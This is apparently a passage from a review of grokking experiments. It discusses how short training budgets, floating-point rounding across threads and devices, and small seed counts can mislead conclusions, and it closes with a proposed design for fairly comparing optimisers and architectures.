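Truong and colleagues made this mistake themselves before they corrected it. In an earlier report, they stopped training at 20,000 steps and concluded that holding an MLP's weight norm 30% above its natural value prevented grokking. With a budget of 30,000 steps, 12 to 14 of the 16 seeds grokked at the usual learning rate. With 160,000, all the seeds in a new set of runs did, the slowest in under 47,000 steps. (They write that no seed grokked before step 20,000, but this can't be true at their two highest learning rates, where the median times were 19,501 and 16,893.)

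Longer training also changed the result for the attention model held 15% above its natural norm. Its test accuracy had levelled off below 90% after 30,000 steps, but the model grokked at about 74,000.

Kataria's conjecture that weight decay below about 1.0 suppresses generalisation, however long training lasts, needs the same caution. No run lasted more than 150,000 steps, and some networks with weaker decay did grok. Below that boundary, many of the settings may simply take longer to generalise than the runs lasted.

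### Same seed, different processor

Rounding alone can determine whether a particular run groks. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Splitting a sum among four threads instead of using one changes the order of addition.

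Ootani tested this on the 11,856-parameter Transformer learning addition modulo 10. The two runs in each pair had the same initial weights, data split and order of examples.

| Change | Pairs | Grokked before | Grokked after | Different outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One processor thread to four | 300 | 74 | 81 | 49 |
| Processor to graphics card | 100 | 86 | 85 | 19 |

Switching from one thread to four lowered one seed's test accuracy from 80% to 0% and raised another's from 25% to 100%. But across all the seeds, the changes nearly cancelled out. Of the 49 seeds whose outcome changed, 28 grokked only with four threads and 21 only with one, and a split this uneven would often arise by chance (p = 0.39). The results don't rule out a small effect on the overall grokking rate, of up to about 7 percentage points from the number of threads and 10 from the device.

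If the two runs in each pair had been unrelated, about 115 of the 300 pairs and 25 of the 100 would have had different outcomes. The seed therefore still had considerable influence when only the thread count changed. When the device changed, the outcomes differed almost as often as they would have with new seeds, so reusing seeds to compare two optimisers may remove less noise than researchers expect.

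These numbers come from a tiny network and depend on the threshold. For thresholds between 60% and 80%, the number of different outcomes ranged from 45 to 62 for threads and from 8 to 23 for the device. Larger networks may be less sensitive.

Ootani ran these tests after early results had suggested three large effects. Two were that changing the thread count seemed to cut success from 95% to 55%, and using a graphics card seemed to cut it from 95% to 45%. Ootani calls these figures success rates but says each result came from one seed, so they may be accuracies. Both effects disappeared over the 300 and 100 pairs.

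In the third case, the network seemed unable to learn a sum of products until it was given more training data. Ootani blames the choice of seed here too, but the network had failed on all ten seeds, so testing more seeds would only have strengthened the wrong conclusion that it couldn't learn the task.

### How little a few seeds prove

A result that appears in every run can still be weak evidence if there are few runs. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) notes that ten successes in ten runs give a 95% confidence interval of 69% to 100% for the true success rate. The same calculation gives a lower limit of 48% for five successes in five runs and 29% for three in three. Manir and Rupa's weight decay sweeps used three seeds per setting.

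Resampling the runs can't make up for having few seeds. *Sampling and Curvature in First-Exit Comparisons for Momentum SGD* (2026) points out that three seeds allow only ten distinct resamples, too few for a trustworthy interval.

The number of seeds a study needs depends on how much the timing of grokking varies between runs. Kataria repeated ten configurations with five seeds each and found a typical standard deviation of 8% of the mean, rising to 18% where grokking was least certain. In Manir and Rupa's tuned comparison on addition, the standard deviation was 24% of the mean for the MLP and 76% for the Transformer. Five seeds could be plenty for Kataria's networks but far too few for that Transformer.

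### A fair comparison

Many studies still give every optimiser the same settings. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares most of its optimisers at a learning rate and weight decay of 0.001, which may suit some of them much better than others.

Two papers have come closer to a fair design. Shirodkar tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for three optimisers on one grokking task, with three seeds per setting. The best median times were 650 steps for AdamW, 800 for SGD and 875 for Muon. But AdamW's best setting grokked on only two of three seeds. If the failure is ranked last, AdamW's median becomes the slower of the two successful times, so its lead over SGD is uncertain. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* instead kept AdamW and varied the architecture, testing seven weight decays with ten seeds each on an MLP, an LSTM and Mamba.

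A small experiment that varies both architecture and optimiser could work like this:

1. Train an MLP and a Transformer with both SGD with momentum and AdamW, which makes four combinations. Feed the MLP concatenated embeddings, so that neither network has the order of the inputs built in as irrelevant.
2. For each combination, try five learning rates with five weight decays, using three seeds per setting. Choose ranges that suit the optimiser, and extend them if the best value lies at the edge.
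3. Retest the three best settings with five new seeds each, and pick the one with the lowest median delay, ranking unfinished runs last.
4. Train the chosen setting with 25 seeds that played no part in the choice.
5. Report first crossing and sustained crossing, and follow every network for the same number of steps after it first reaches the threshold.

It matters to retest a sweep's best setting with fresh seeds because it often won by luck, as Manir and Rupa's Transformer setting probably did. Luck can affect stability as well as speed. Janati and colleagues chose their AdamW setting because its accuracy never dipped after grokking in the sweep, but it did dip with other seeds.

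The fixed follow-up matters because, under a fixed total budget, a network that groks early has more time left in which to collapse.

| Stage | Runs per combination | Runs in total |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning (25 settings, 3 seeds) | 75 | 300 |
| Retesting (3 settings, 5 seeds) | 15 | 60 |
| Final test (25 seeds) | 25 | 100 |
| Total | 115 | 460 |

If results vary as much as they did in Manir and Rupa's tuned comparison, 25 seeds would give roughly an 85% chance of detecting a gap between two networks as large as the one they found. Detecting an interaction of the same size, meaning a difference in that gap between optimisers, would take about twice as many seeds and bring the total to 560 runs. Adding Muon as a third optimiser would increase the number of runs by half in either case.

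Wang's study used 258 runs, so 460 would not be unusual. Manir and Rupa's introductory run took ten minutes, and at that rate 460 runs would take a little over three days. The larger networks would be slower, but the runs are independent and could be spread over several machines.
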